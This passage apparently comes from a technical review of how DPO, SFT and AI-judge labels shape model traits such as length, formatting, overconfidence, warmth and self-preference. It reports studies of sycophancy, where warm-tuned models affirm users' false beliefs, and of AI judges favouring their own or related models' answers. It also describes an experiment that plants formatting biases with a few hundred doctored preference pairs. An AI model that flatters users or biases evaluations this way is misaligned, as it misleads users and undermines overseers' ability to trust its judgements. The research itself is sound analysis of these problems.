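The researchers trained the models as in their signature experiment, again with a beta of 0.1. The table shows the results on 300 new prompts, with 95% intervals over three seeds.

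| Model | Tokens before DPO | Tokens after DPO | Markdown before DPO | Markdown after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 289 | 385 ± 4 | 58.3% | 61.8% ± 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 310 | 378 ± 5 | 56.0% | 56.7% ± 3.4 |

DPO made answers 96 tokens (33%) longer in the smaller model and 68 tokens (22%) longer in the larger one. The real increase may be greater, because generation stopped at 512 tokens. The share of answers with Markdown rose only slightly, within the noise.

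They also tried two other losses, and the results help locate the cause of the extra length. Their own method keeps the sum over tokens but adds a separate term to absorb the raters' preference for long answers. It removed 45% to 51% of the added length. The correction from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* instead leaves the preference in the labels alone and makes both answers contribute the same number of tokens. With this loss, answers averaged 421 tokens in the smaller model and 383 in the larger one, no shorter than with plain DPO.

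So the labels explain about half of the growth in length on this dataset, and there is no sign that the sum over tokens explains the rest. The other half may come from pairs in which the longer answer was better, or from a preference for length in pairs whose lengths differed by less than the 1.5 threshold. The comparison didn't include Liu and colleagues' loss, so it doesn't rule out their version of the argument, but for now the evidence for the labels is stronger.

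### Learning a preference without showing it

The raters favoured Markdown as much as length. Through DPO, both models learned to score answers with Markdown higher, but they didn't write noticeably more of them. Ferrara and colleagues checked how often the implicit reward predicted the raters' choices on pairs they had kept out of training. In both models, it was right about 7 percentage points more often when only one answer had Markdown than when both or neither did. For length, the corresponding gaps were 13 points in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one.

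Part of the explanation is that Markdown had fewer chances to influence training. Only 26% of the judgments compared an answer with Markdown to one without, while 59% compared a long answer to a short one.

The two measurements also differ in sensitivity. The implicit reward predicts a choice correctly whenever it ranks the two answers in the right order, even if the difference is tiny. The outputs change only if training shifts the model enough to alter what it writes, and how large a shift that takes depends on how undecided the model was. Suppose that DPO doubles the odds of using Markdown for every prompt. If the model started at 58% on each prompt, it would end up at 73%. If instead it used Markdown 99% of the time on some prompts, such as requests for instructions, and 1% of the time on others, such as small talk, an overall rate of 57.8% would rise only to 58.5%. Ferrara and colleagues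 didn't measure how the rate varied between prompts, so this is only a possible explanation.

Length, by contrast, depends on whether the model stops or continues at the end of each paragraph. If it stops 20% of the time, its answers average five paragraphs. Cutting the odds of stopping by 30%, a much smaller change than a doubling, raises the average to 6.7 paragraphs. This increase of about a third is roughly how much the 0.5B model's answers grew.

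The Markdown rate also counts an answer with one bold word the same as one with ten headings, so it wouldn't show heavier formatting within answers. Ferrara and colleagues adjusted the rate to the lengths of the reference model's answers, so a method can't lower it just by shortening answers. But the adjustment also removes any increase in Markdown that comes with greater length, and users would still see that increase.

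The preference for Markdown may partly be a preference for length, because formatted answers are often longer. When Ferrara and colleagues trained with a length penalty and no correction for formatting, the Markdown gap went from about +7 points to between −3 and −4. A length penalty should have this effect only if Markdown and length tend to occur together in the preference pairs.

For Zephyr, another DPO model, feature counts in the training pairs are a poor guide to what the implicit reward favours, because they don't separate a feature from everything that goes with it. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, where 34.5% of the chosen answers and 27.9% of the rejected ones contained lists. But when Zhang and colleagues tested its implicit reward on 200 pairs that were identical except for a list, they found no preference either way. On pairs that differed only in exclamation marks, it favoured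 the version with them 72% of the time, although exclamation marks were slightly less common in the chosen answers.

### The same answers with different labels

Geng and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by changing only the source of the labels. They had GPT-4o choose the winners in the Qwen2.5 pairs that they had previously labelled by model size, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT again on the new labels.

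The average benchmark score was 62.9, close to the result with the size rule. But on the prompts from AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well models follow instructions, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters (roughly 35 words) longer. This increase came from changing about one label in five. The model also scored lower on the test, which corrects for length. Both runs used the loss that divides by length, so the difference doesn't depend on the sum over tokens.

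Geng and colleagues think GPT-4o's preference for longer answers is the likely cause. They didn't measure that preference on these pairs, but the explanation fits the audits of AI judges. The size rule also isn't a neutral comparison. Its chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and its rejected answers 777, perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Training on the rule could have pushed the model towards shorter answers, so some of the 200-character difference may come from the rule rather than from GPT-4o. The researchers also tuned the training settings separately for the two versions. The experiment is good evidence that the label source affects length, but it doesn't show how far GPT-4o's labels would move a model from a neutral starting point.

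### A few hundred pairs about bold text

Zhang and colleagues controlled the bias more tightly by adding it themselves. They took UltraFeedback pairs in which one answer scored clearly higher, and removed every sample containing the pattern under study, either bold text or lists. Then they added a small number of pairs whose answers were identical except that the chosen one had the pattern. They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on this data and tested them on 200 other pairs that differed only in the pattern.

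| Share of added pairs | Reward model prefers bold text | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

With 200 test pairs, chance could move each figure by about 7 points, but the overall rise is far larger. The biggest addition in the table is at most about 500 pairs.

The experiment shows that a model can learn a rare feature from very few consistent examples, but not that less than 1% of bad labels can corrupt any preference dataset. The researchers had removed all the other examples of bold text or lists, so the few badly labeled pairs were the only evidence about the pattern, and they were all consistent. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of other pairs would also contain lists, and in many of them the answer with the list would lose. The experiment doesn't show whether a few examples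 can outweigh many that disagree.

These figures also describe separate reward models. DPO fits its implicit reward with the same kind of loss, so a similar sensitivity is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues didn't run DPO on the doctored data. They used the reward models to produce labels instead.

In the offline experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts before training began. A reward model ranked each set of five, and the researchers ran DPO on the best and worst answers with a beta of 0.1. They repeated this with four reward models: one without added pairs, one biased towards bold text, one biased towards lists, and one biased towards both. All four trained models used more bold text and more lists than before training, but the size of the increase depended on the reward model. The one biased towards bold text led to more bold text than the one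 without added pairs.

The added bias explains only the difference between the reward models, since even the one without added pairs, which was neutral on lists in the direct test, led to more lists. Its labels may have favoured answers that were better in other ways and also happened to contain lists. Taking the best and worst of five answers probably also strengthens the effect of a biased scorer, because these two are more likely than a random pair to differ in a feature it rewards.

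In separate online experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the reward model biased towards both bold text and lists, and a version of Llama 3 8B that used much less formatting. With the same number of queries to the reward model, online DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, both increased bold text and lists more than offline DPO did. The online DPO model used about as much formatting after its first round, on 20,000 prompts, as the offline model did after training on 60,000, so the extra growth came in the later rounds.

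Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the continual search for text that the reward model scores highly. Online DPO has another reason. They also replaced the reference model with the latest model at the start of each round, so the effects of the rounds compound, as in repeated selection. In the ideal case, three rounds with a beta of 0.1 are equivalent to one with a beta of 0.033, so formatting would have increased further even if fresh answers had made no difference. Repeating offline DPO with a new reference model each time should have the same compounding effect.

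## Confident tone, caution and social attitudes

A model asked for the capital of Mauritania can answer "It's Nouakchott", "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". All three name the right city, but a label source may still prefer one of them. Tone is harder to study than length or Markdown because the right amount of doubt depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, so a label source that always prefers the plain version will sometimes be right.

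### An early finding about hedging

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced the overconfident wording of chat models from 2023 to preference data. They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score openings such as "I think it's" in reply to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these scores are Bradley-Terry rewards, a typical plain opening beats an emphatic one about 96% of the time and a hedged one more than 99% of the time.

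The four datasets behind that reward model, which include the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, show a much weaker pattern. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones, while hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. The raters slightly preferred plain text to both, and when they compared a hedged text with an emphatic one, they tended to reject the hedged text. This was not a controlled comparison, however. People and models often hedge when they know less, so the raters may have rejected some of the hedged texts because they were worse.

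Even a gap this small could matter under DPO. If hedged texts are rarely compared with each other, these figures imply that a hedged text beats an unhedged one about 47% of the time, which corresponds to a reward penalty of about 0.12. With a beta of 0.1, the ideal DPO model would hedge about a third as often as the reference model and use emphatic phrases less than half as often.

Zhou and colleagues expected the problem to carry over to DPO but didn't train a model to check. Their evidence about training comes from RLHF. In the GPT-3 family, the base and supervised fine-tuned models used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF model did the reverse.

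People can rely too much on a model even when it states its answers without emphasis. In a trivia game that the same researchers ran, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the model hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Removing only the hedges in training would therefore be enough to make users trust wrong answers more.

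### AI judges and hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested the same tendency in AI judges. It used 823 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to an instruction, and added hedges or emphatic phrases to either answer. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer.

| Judge | Both plain | Correct one emphatic | Correct one hedged | Incorrect one hedged |
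|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 96.2% |

All five judges ranked the three tones in the same order as the OpenAssistant reward model, with plain first and hedged last. They also rejected incorrect answers more often when those answers contained a hedge. A judge that rewarded well-placed doubt would give some credit for a hedge on an incorrect answer, though it might reasonably mark down a hedge on a correct one.

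Penalizing hedges was partly defensible in the pairwise test, because the task was to find the correct answer, and a judge that can't tell which answer is correct may treat a hedge as a clue. A second test removed this justification by giving the judge a reference answer and asking whether a single answer was correct. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain form, 91.2% with emphatic phrases and only 73.7% with hedges. With hedges, Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 86.5% to 88.5%. The penalty therefore depends on the judge and the task. GPT-4o was the most robust of the five judges in the pairwise test but one of the least robust in this one.

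Human judges gave nearly identical verdicts in all three conditions, with accuracies of 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%. This doesn't contradict the pattern in the preference datasets, because the nine participants were checking answers against a key rather than saying which answer they liked better.

The penalty for hedging can outweigh a real difference in quality. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's. That is a drop of about 1.6 in log-odds, larger than the Markdown bonus of 1 in the earlier examples. With a beta of 0.5, the ideal DPO model trained on such labels would have about a twentieth of its original odds of hedging. With a beta of 0.1, it would practically never hedge. However, these judges date from 2024, and the hedges were added regardless of how reliable each answer was,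 so a current judge reading natural answers may behave differently.

### Confidence after SFT and DPO

A model can also be overconfident without using emphatic phrases. It may write "It's Nouakchott" whether it gives that answer a probability of 50% or 99%. These probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are correct. Most recent experiments measure these probabilities rather than the wording.

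In theory, SFT and DPO should differ in how they affect the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose that one of two answers is right in 70% of similar training cases. The optimum for SFT is to give that answer a probability of 70%. For DPO with a beta of 0.1, starting from equal probabilities, the optimum is 99.98%, because DPO amplifies the majority verdict. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make a similar argument in *Know When You're Wrong*. They tested it by training Qwen3 4B on identical data with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. SFT reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable.

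The tasks had known correct answers, so this overconfidence didn't come from a judge biased against hedging. It suggests that DPO can make a model overconfident even when the labels are sound. The good result for SFT is less general, because Qwen3 4B had already gone through reinforcement learning, which had probably damaged its calibration, and for the open-ended tasks the researchers used only the model's own correct answers. SFT on answers that a judge preferred might not help.

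Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found a less favourable effect of SFT. They put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many of these as the base models. This is partly because tuned models are near-certain more often, including when they are right. But the error rate among near-certain answers also rose, from 2.6% to 26% for Qwen3 8B and from 2.6% to 11% for Llama 3.1 8B.

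Those comparisons cover all of post-training, which can include reinforcement learning. To separate the stages, Huang and colleagues followed one Llama 3.1 8B model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They report that SFT concentrated probability on fewer possible answers and that preference optimization then widened the gap in probability between the top answer and the others, even when the top answer was wrong. Their result differs from Xie, Liu and Yao's, possibly because ordinary SFT data also teaches a model to answer directly when it lacks the knowledge.

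Their most direct evidence about DPO comes from training Mistral 7B for several passes through the data, first with the standard DPO loss and then separately with a version that limits how far training can push the chosen and rejected answers apart. The limit reduced errors made with near certainty by up to 35%, or 850 answers, so the lack of a limit in standard DPO probably caused some of them. The effect may be smaller with a single pass, which many developers use.

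In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), DPO also made a model worse at catching its own mistakes. Before training, the model flagged 67.8% of its errors when it checked its work. It flagged 44.7% after training on one kind of preference pair and 46.3% after training on another. The trained models were more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to spot, which would explain part of the drop.

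DPO doesn't always increase confidence, however. *LoVeC* (2025) trained models to state their confidence in what they write, using preference pairs that GPT-4o had labelled by checking the facts. Llama 3 8B Instruct was severely overconfident both before training and after the SFT version of the method, but the DPO version brought its stated confidence closer to its accuracy. This reverses the ranking in Xie, Liu and Yao's experiment, probably because *LoVeC*'s labels rewarded an appropriate level of confidence, whereas labels that only mark the correct answer don't stop DPO from raising confidence past the right probability. SFT can also teach better hedging, at least with data made for the purpose. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) mentions Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a 2025 fine-tuning method that improved how well a model's hedges matched its uncertainty.

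None of these experiments tested whether a judge's bias against hedging carries over to the wording of a model trained on its labels. That would require training one model on labels from a judge that penalizes hedges and another on neutral labels for the same answers, then counting the hedges each one writes. The audits show that some judges penalize hedging, and DPO theory predicts that a model trained on their labels will hedge less, but there is little direct evidence from offline training.

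In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a penalty for length. The model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change. They argue that the same thing can happen with DPO, but this experiment doesn't test that.

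### Warm answers and false beliefs

There is good evidence that SFT on a warm tone can change what a model says as well as how it says it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations to make them warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts. They then used SFT to train five models on the rewritten responses: two Llama models, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o.

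The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and to 12.1 points when the user expressed both a false belief and an emotion. The researchers report that the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

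Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Fine-tuning in general was not the cause, because three of the models did about as well as before or better after training on "cold" rewrites of the same responses. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the 7.4-point gap only to 7.0. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model's score on one test, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem.

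It is less clear where the false agreement came from. The models may have learned from earlier human text that warm speakers avoid contradicting people, in which case training them to be warm would also make them agree more. But GPT-4o may also have softened some corrections while rewriting them, and the researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. The cold rewrites don't show which explanation is right, because rewriting in a cold style gives no reason to soften corrections.

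This experiment suggests that a bias towards a friendly tone could make a model less accurate, even if every friendly answer in the training data were correct. The 40% is not an estimate of how a judge that favours warm answers would affect a model, because no one chose between answers in the experiment. Every training answer was a warm rewrite, whereas one round of selection by a judge changes the mix of training answers much less.

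### A preference that appeared at the DPO stage

Some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training, which lets researchers see when a trait appears. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) used such copies to study a preference for harmless tasks. The test gives the model a user message saying that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request, one harmless and one harmful. The message stops just before the result. A model that only predicts text should give heads and tails equal probability. The score is the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, averaged over 400 versions that vary the tasks, their order and the side of the coin assigned to each.

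Base models mostly scored near zero. Many instruction-tuned models favoured the harmless outcome, with scores from 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.66 for Qwen2.5 14B, which gave that outcome a probability of about 83%. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the score stayed flat through SFT and rose sharply at the DPO stage. Reinforcement learning then left it unchanged when the test appeared as plain text, but raised it further when the test used the model's chat format.

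OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same stages but stayed close to the base model's score throughout. Its preference pairs contrast a strong and a weak model's work on reasoning tasks, while the Instruct version's pairs rank chat answers. Nguyen concludes that the preference probably came from pairs about how an assistant should behave rather than from DPO itself. This fits the theory, because DPO can't amplify a trait that doesn't help predict the labels. But the two models come from different releases, and the comparison doesn't control for other differences in their training.

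### What stage comparisons can and cannot show

Comparing training stages shows when a trait appeared, but a DPO stage introduces new prompts, answers and labels and a different loss all at once. For the Instruct model, the AI judge may have favoured cautious answers, or the models that wrote the best answers may also have been the most cautious. The prompts may also contribute, since a model learns a preference about harmful requests more easily from data that contains many such requests. Separating these causes would require changing one at a time, for example by having another judge relabel the same answers, as Geng and colleagues did for length.

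The timing also depends on the test. A model might start refusing harmful requests after SFT but show a preference in the coin-flip test only after DPO. Although the coin-flip score jumped at DPO, training without preference pairs can also change it. Nguyen tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on assistant answers in one narrow subject, either reckless advice about extreme sports or reckless advice about finance. The score fell from 0.08 to −0.14 and −0.17, which means the models had learned to favour the harmful outcome.

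A trait can also remain almost unchanged after DPO. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested OLMo 2 1B on 1,677 sentence pairs, with one sentence expressing a social stereotype and the other reversing it. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 0.5 means no overall preference. The score was 0.591 after SFT, 0.599 after DPO and 0.597 in the final model.

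The change at DPO is about 14 sentence pairs. Chance differences in which test sentences were chosen could move a single score by about 40 pairs in either direction, so the change is not evidence that DPO increased stereotyping. Most of the preference formed much earlier, when the score rose from 0.46 to 0.58 in roughly the first 7% of pre-training. The model was then learning which words tend to occur together.

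DPO can still change social associations. Ferrara and colleagues used it, with votes that consistently favoured one group, to shift the names in a model's signatures almost entirely to that group. OLMo 2's associations may have stayed stable because few of its preference pairs differed in stereotypes, or because the labels favoured neither side. Yahia and colleagues didn't examine the pairs, so their result can't distinguish between these explanations. The test also measures the probability a model assigns to ready-made sentences, so a chat model could become more careful in its own answers without its score changing.

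Whether a trait acquired from preference labels is a bias also depends on what the developers wanted. Most developers want an assistant that prefers harmless tasks, and if they choose labels that favour such answers, the training has worked as intended. The effect on the coin flip was unintended. The training loss covers only the assistant's words, but the learned preference also changed the model's predictions of what a user would write.

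## The judge's own style in the trained model

Most AI judges are chat models that also write answers, and a judge may give higher ratings to answers that resemble its own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate answers from itself or its model family higher than their quality warrants. It pushes each trained model towards the style of the judge that labelled its data, whereas a general bias towards length pushes all trained models in the same direction.

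### Self-preference and real quality

A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time may be biased, or its answers may be better 70% of the time. To separate the two, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract an outside estimate of quality. They extend the Bradley-Terry model with a bonus $b$ that the judge gives to its own text:

$$\text{self-preference} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta)\big]$$

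Here $\delta$ is the difference in quality between the judge's own answer and the other answer. The first term is how often the judge picks its own answer, and the second is how often an unbiased judge would pick it. Chen and colleagues estimated the second term by averaging the verdicts of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 pairs that people also judged, this average matched the human verdict 74% of the time.

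The correction can reverse a conclusion. Outside judges chose Qwen2.5 72B's answers over Llama 3.1 70B's 54.5% of the time. Qwen chose its own answers in 52.3% of pairs, so it slightly underrated itself. Llama chose Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same pairs, so it overrated its own by 4.5 percentage points. Comparing only the two models' choices would have suggested mild self-preference in Qwen.

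The measure understates self-preference when the two models differ a lot in quality. A bonus of 0.5 adds 12 points to a judge's win rate if the answers are equally good, but only 4 if its own answer is better by 2 units of reward. The measure can also overstate self-preference when the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. If its own answers should win 8% of the time and it picks at random, it scores 42 points without having any preference for itself.

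One of the study's main findings, according to Chen and colleagues, is that larger judges are less biased. With Llama 3.1 70B as the opponent, self-preference fell from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 2.1 for Qwen2.5 14B. But this drop may have occurred because the smallest model was guessing.

### Weak judges and biased judges

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested directly whether judges vote for their own worse answers out of self-preference or confusion. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and recorded how likely the judge was to vote for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the reference. Since the judge, the question and the reference stayed the same, a judge that was merely confused should vote for both losing answers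 equally often.

They applied this control to four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', with 37,448 comparisons in total. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows four Qwen2.5 judges on general instructions.

| Judge | Probability of voting for its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
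|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The control reverses the trend with model size. The smallest judge performed close to chance and didn't favour its own answers, while the larger judges made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes favoured their own answers more. A larger model also loses fewer comparisons, so it has fewer chances to give itself an undeserved win. The control isn't perfect, because two answers can both lose to the reference and still differ in quality, and on open-ended tasks other AI judges decided which answers had lost. Even so, it makes most of the older, larger estimates of self-preference hard to trust.

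### Comparing judges with people and with other judges

*PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark by Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), measures self-preference using 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with human preferences on five criteria. For each judge and related model, the benchmark score is how much more often the judge prefers that model's answers than people do, minus the corresponding excess for six control judges. For example, if people prefer the related model's answers 50% of the time, the judge 62% and the control judges 55%, the excesses are 12 and 5 points, and the self-preference score is 7.

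Nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related model had positive scores, from 5.2 to 11.0 points. The highest was GPT-5's score for GPT-4's answers. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured answers from two older Claude models by 7.6 and 6.3 points. But judges did not always favour models from their own family. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked GPT-4's down by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B marked its own down by 3.2. The average score across the combinations was 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but only 1.7 for safety.

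The human labels don't affect these scores if all the judges return a verdict on every pair. In the example, the human rate of 50% is subtracted from both 62 and 55, so the difference would be 7 whatever the human rate was. A positive score therefore means that a judge chooses a related model's answers more often than the control judges do, but not necessarily more often than people do. It still helps a developer predict how the labels would change with a different judge.

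Compared with other judges, newer models also favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge, even those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found much more mixed results when they compared only answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, then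 subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred other models' answers, consistently choosing its own in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%. Llama 3.2 3B's near-zero result is uninformative because the model almost never gave the same verdict in both orders of the answers.

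The baseline can't remove general tastes such as a preference for long answers, though Yang and colleagues intended it to. In a pair from two other models, either answer can be the one counted, so the baseline is on average half the rate of consistent verdicts. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. The matching is also rough, since GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap that counted as equal.

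Checking an AI judge against human ratings avoids the circularity of checking it against other AI judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) used expert ratings of more than 5,000 answers to adjust for quality, and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers, and those of related models, too highly. So self-preference exists in some judges, but a developer can't assume its size or even its direction in a particular judge.

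### Style as part of the cause

Some of a model's preference for its own answers depends on how the answers are written. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when the style was "attractive", and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's fell from 8.4 to 5.9 when it was humorous. They also fine-tuned the base versions of these two models on the same dialogues. Self-preference was then 2.1 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers tuned on different data.

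If judges respond to style, they may also favour another model that has learned to write like them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use that term for the inflated scores a judge gives to a model trained on data from that judge or from a related model.

### Measuring preference leakage

Li and colleagues gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They then used SFT to train three copies of Mistral 7B, one on each model's answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from the pre-trained versions because an instruction-tuned model might already have learned another model's style. The three source models then judged the fine-tuned models' answers against each other on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions).

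The table shows two judges' verdicts on the same pair of Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2.

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The leakage score compares the win rate each student gets from its own teacher with the student's average win rate across the two judges. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, and GPT-4o gives it a win rate 19.9% higher than that in relative terms. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and Gemini gives it a win rate 16.9% higher. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. For evenly matched students, it roughly equals the gap in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which is 18.3 here.

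The table gives the scores for all six pairs of judges, averaged over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later experiment.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
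| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Four of the six pairs show clear leakage, and both pairs near zero include Llama. The score measures only disagreement between two judges, so a score near zero doesn't mean that they are unbiased. GPT-4o and Llama might both be neutral between the two students, or they might share a bias towards one of them. A high score also doesn't show which judge caused it.

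Three people compared the students' answers on 100 questions. Relative to their majority vote, Gemini favoured its own student most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. Gemini's bias could explain much of the leakage in the pairs that include Gemini, but not the disagreement between GPT-4o and Claude.

Leakage, like self-preference in *PRIMEAPE*, varied by subject. It was lowest on mathematics, where there is a definite answer, and higher on writing and programming. Smaller students tended to have somewhat higher leakage scores. For example, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 26.8% with Llama 3 1B students and 23.4% with 8B students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting, but they didn't test this.

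### Distant relatives

A developer might try to avoid leakage by using one model to write the training answers and another to judge the result. How well this works depends on how closely the two models are related. The table shows scores for Mistral students in the GPT-4o and Gemini experiment.

| Relation between the writer of the data and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
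| Writer is a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer is a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers generated the training data for a new Mistral model. Nearly all of the leakage remained, even though the new model was not trained on any text from GPT-4o or Gemini. A developer who trains a model on an open model's answers may therefore unknowingly give it the style of the open model's own teacher.

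The close-version judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The older judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Their low score may mean that their preferences differ from those of the newer models, but a weaker judge's verdicts are also more random, which would lower the score even if its preferences were the same.

When Li and colleagues replaced some of the teacher's answers with human-written text or answers from other models, the leakage score fell roughly in line with the teacher's share. They found no share below which the effect disappeared.

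### Copied answers and bare verdicts

The results so far come from students that copied their teacher's text, but in offline preference training the judge may contribute only verdicts. Li and colleagues compared the two cases using Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as teachers and judges. They also tried putting a few of the teacher's answers in the student's prompt as examples, without training on them.

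| Method | What the student received | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30,000 answers by the teacher | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO | The teacher's verdicts on pairs of answers | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | Four answers by the teacher | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

The leakage from DPO was less than a quarter of that from SFT. This makes sense because a 200-word answer in SFT shows the student 200 of the teacher's word choices, along with its headings and the order of its points, whereas a verdict in DPO is a single bit. If neither of the two answers being compared reads like GPT-4o's prose, its verdict can't do much to teach the student to write that way.

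But the 5.2% score counts only differences between GPT-4o's student and Gemini's, so it leaves out any bias the two judges share. If both judges like Markdown, their verdicts push both students towards it, and the effect cancels out. The two sets of labels must also overlap. If the judges agree on 75% of pairs, for instance, the students' labels differ on only a quarter of the data, while SFT students learn from a different text for every prompt.

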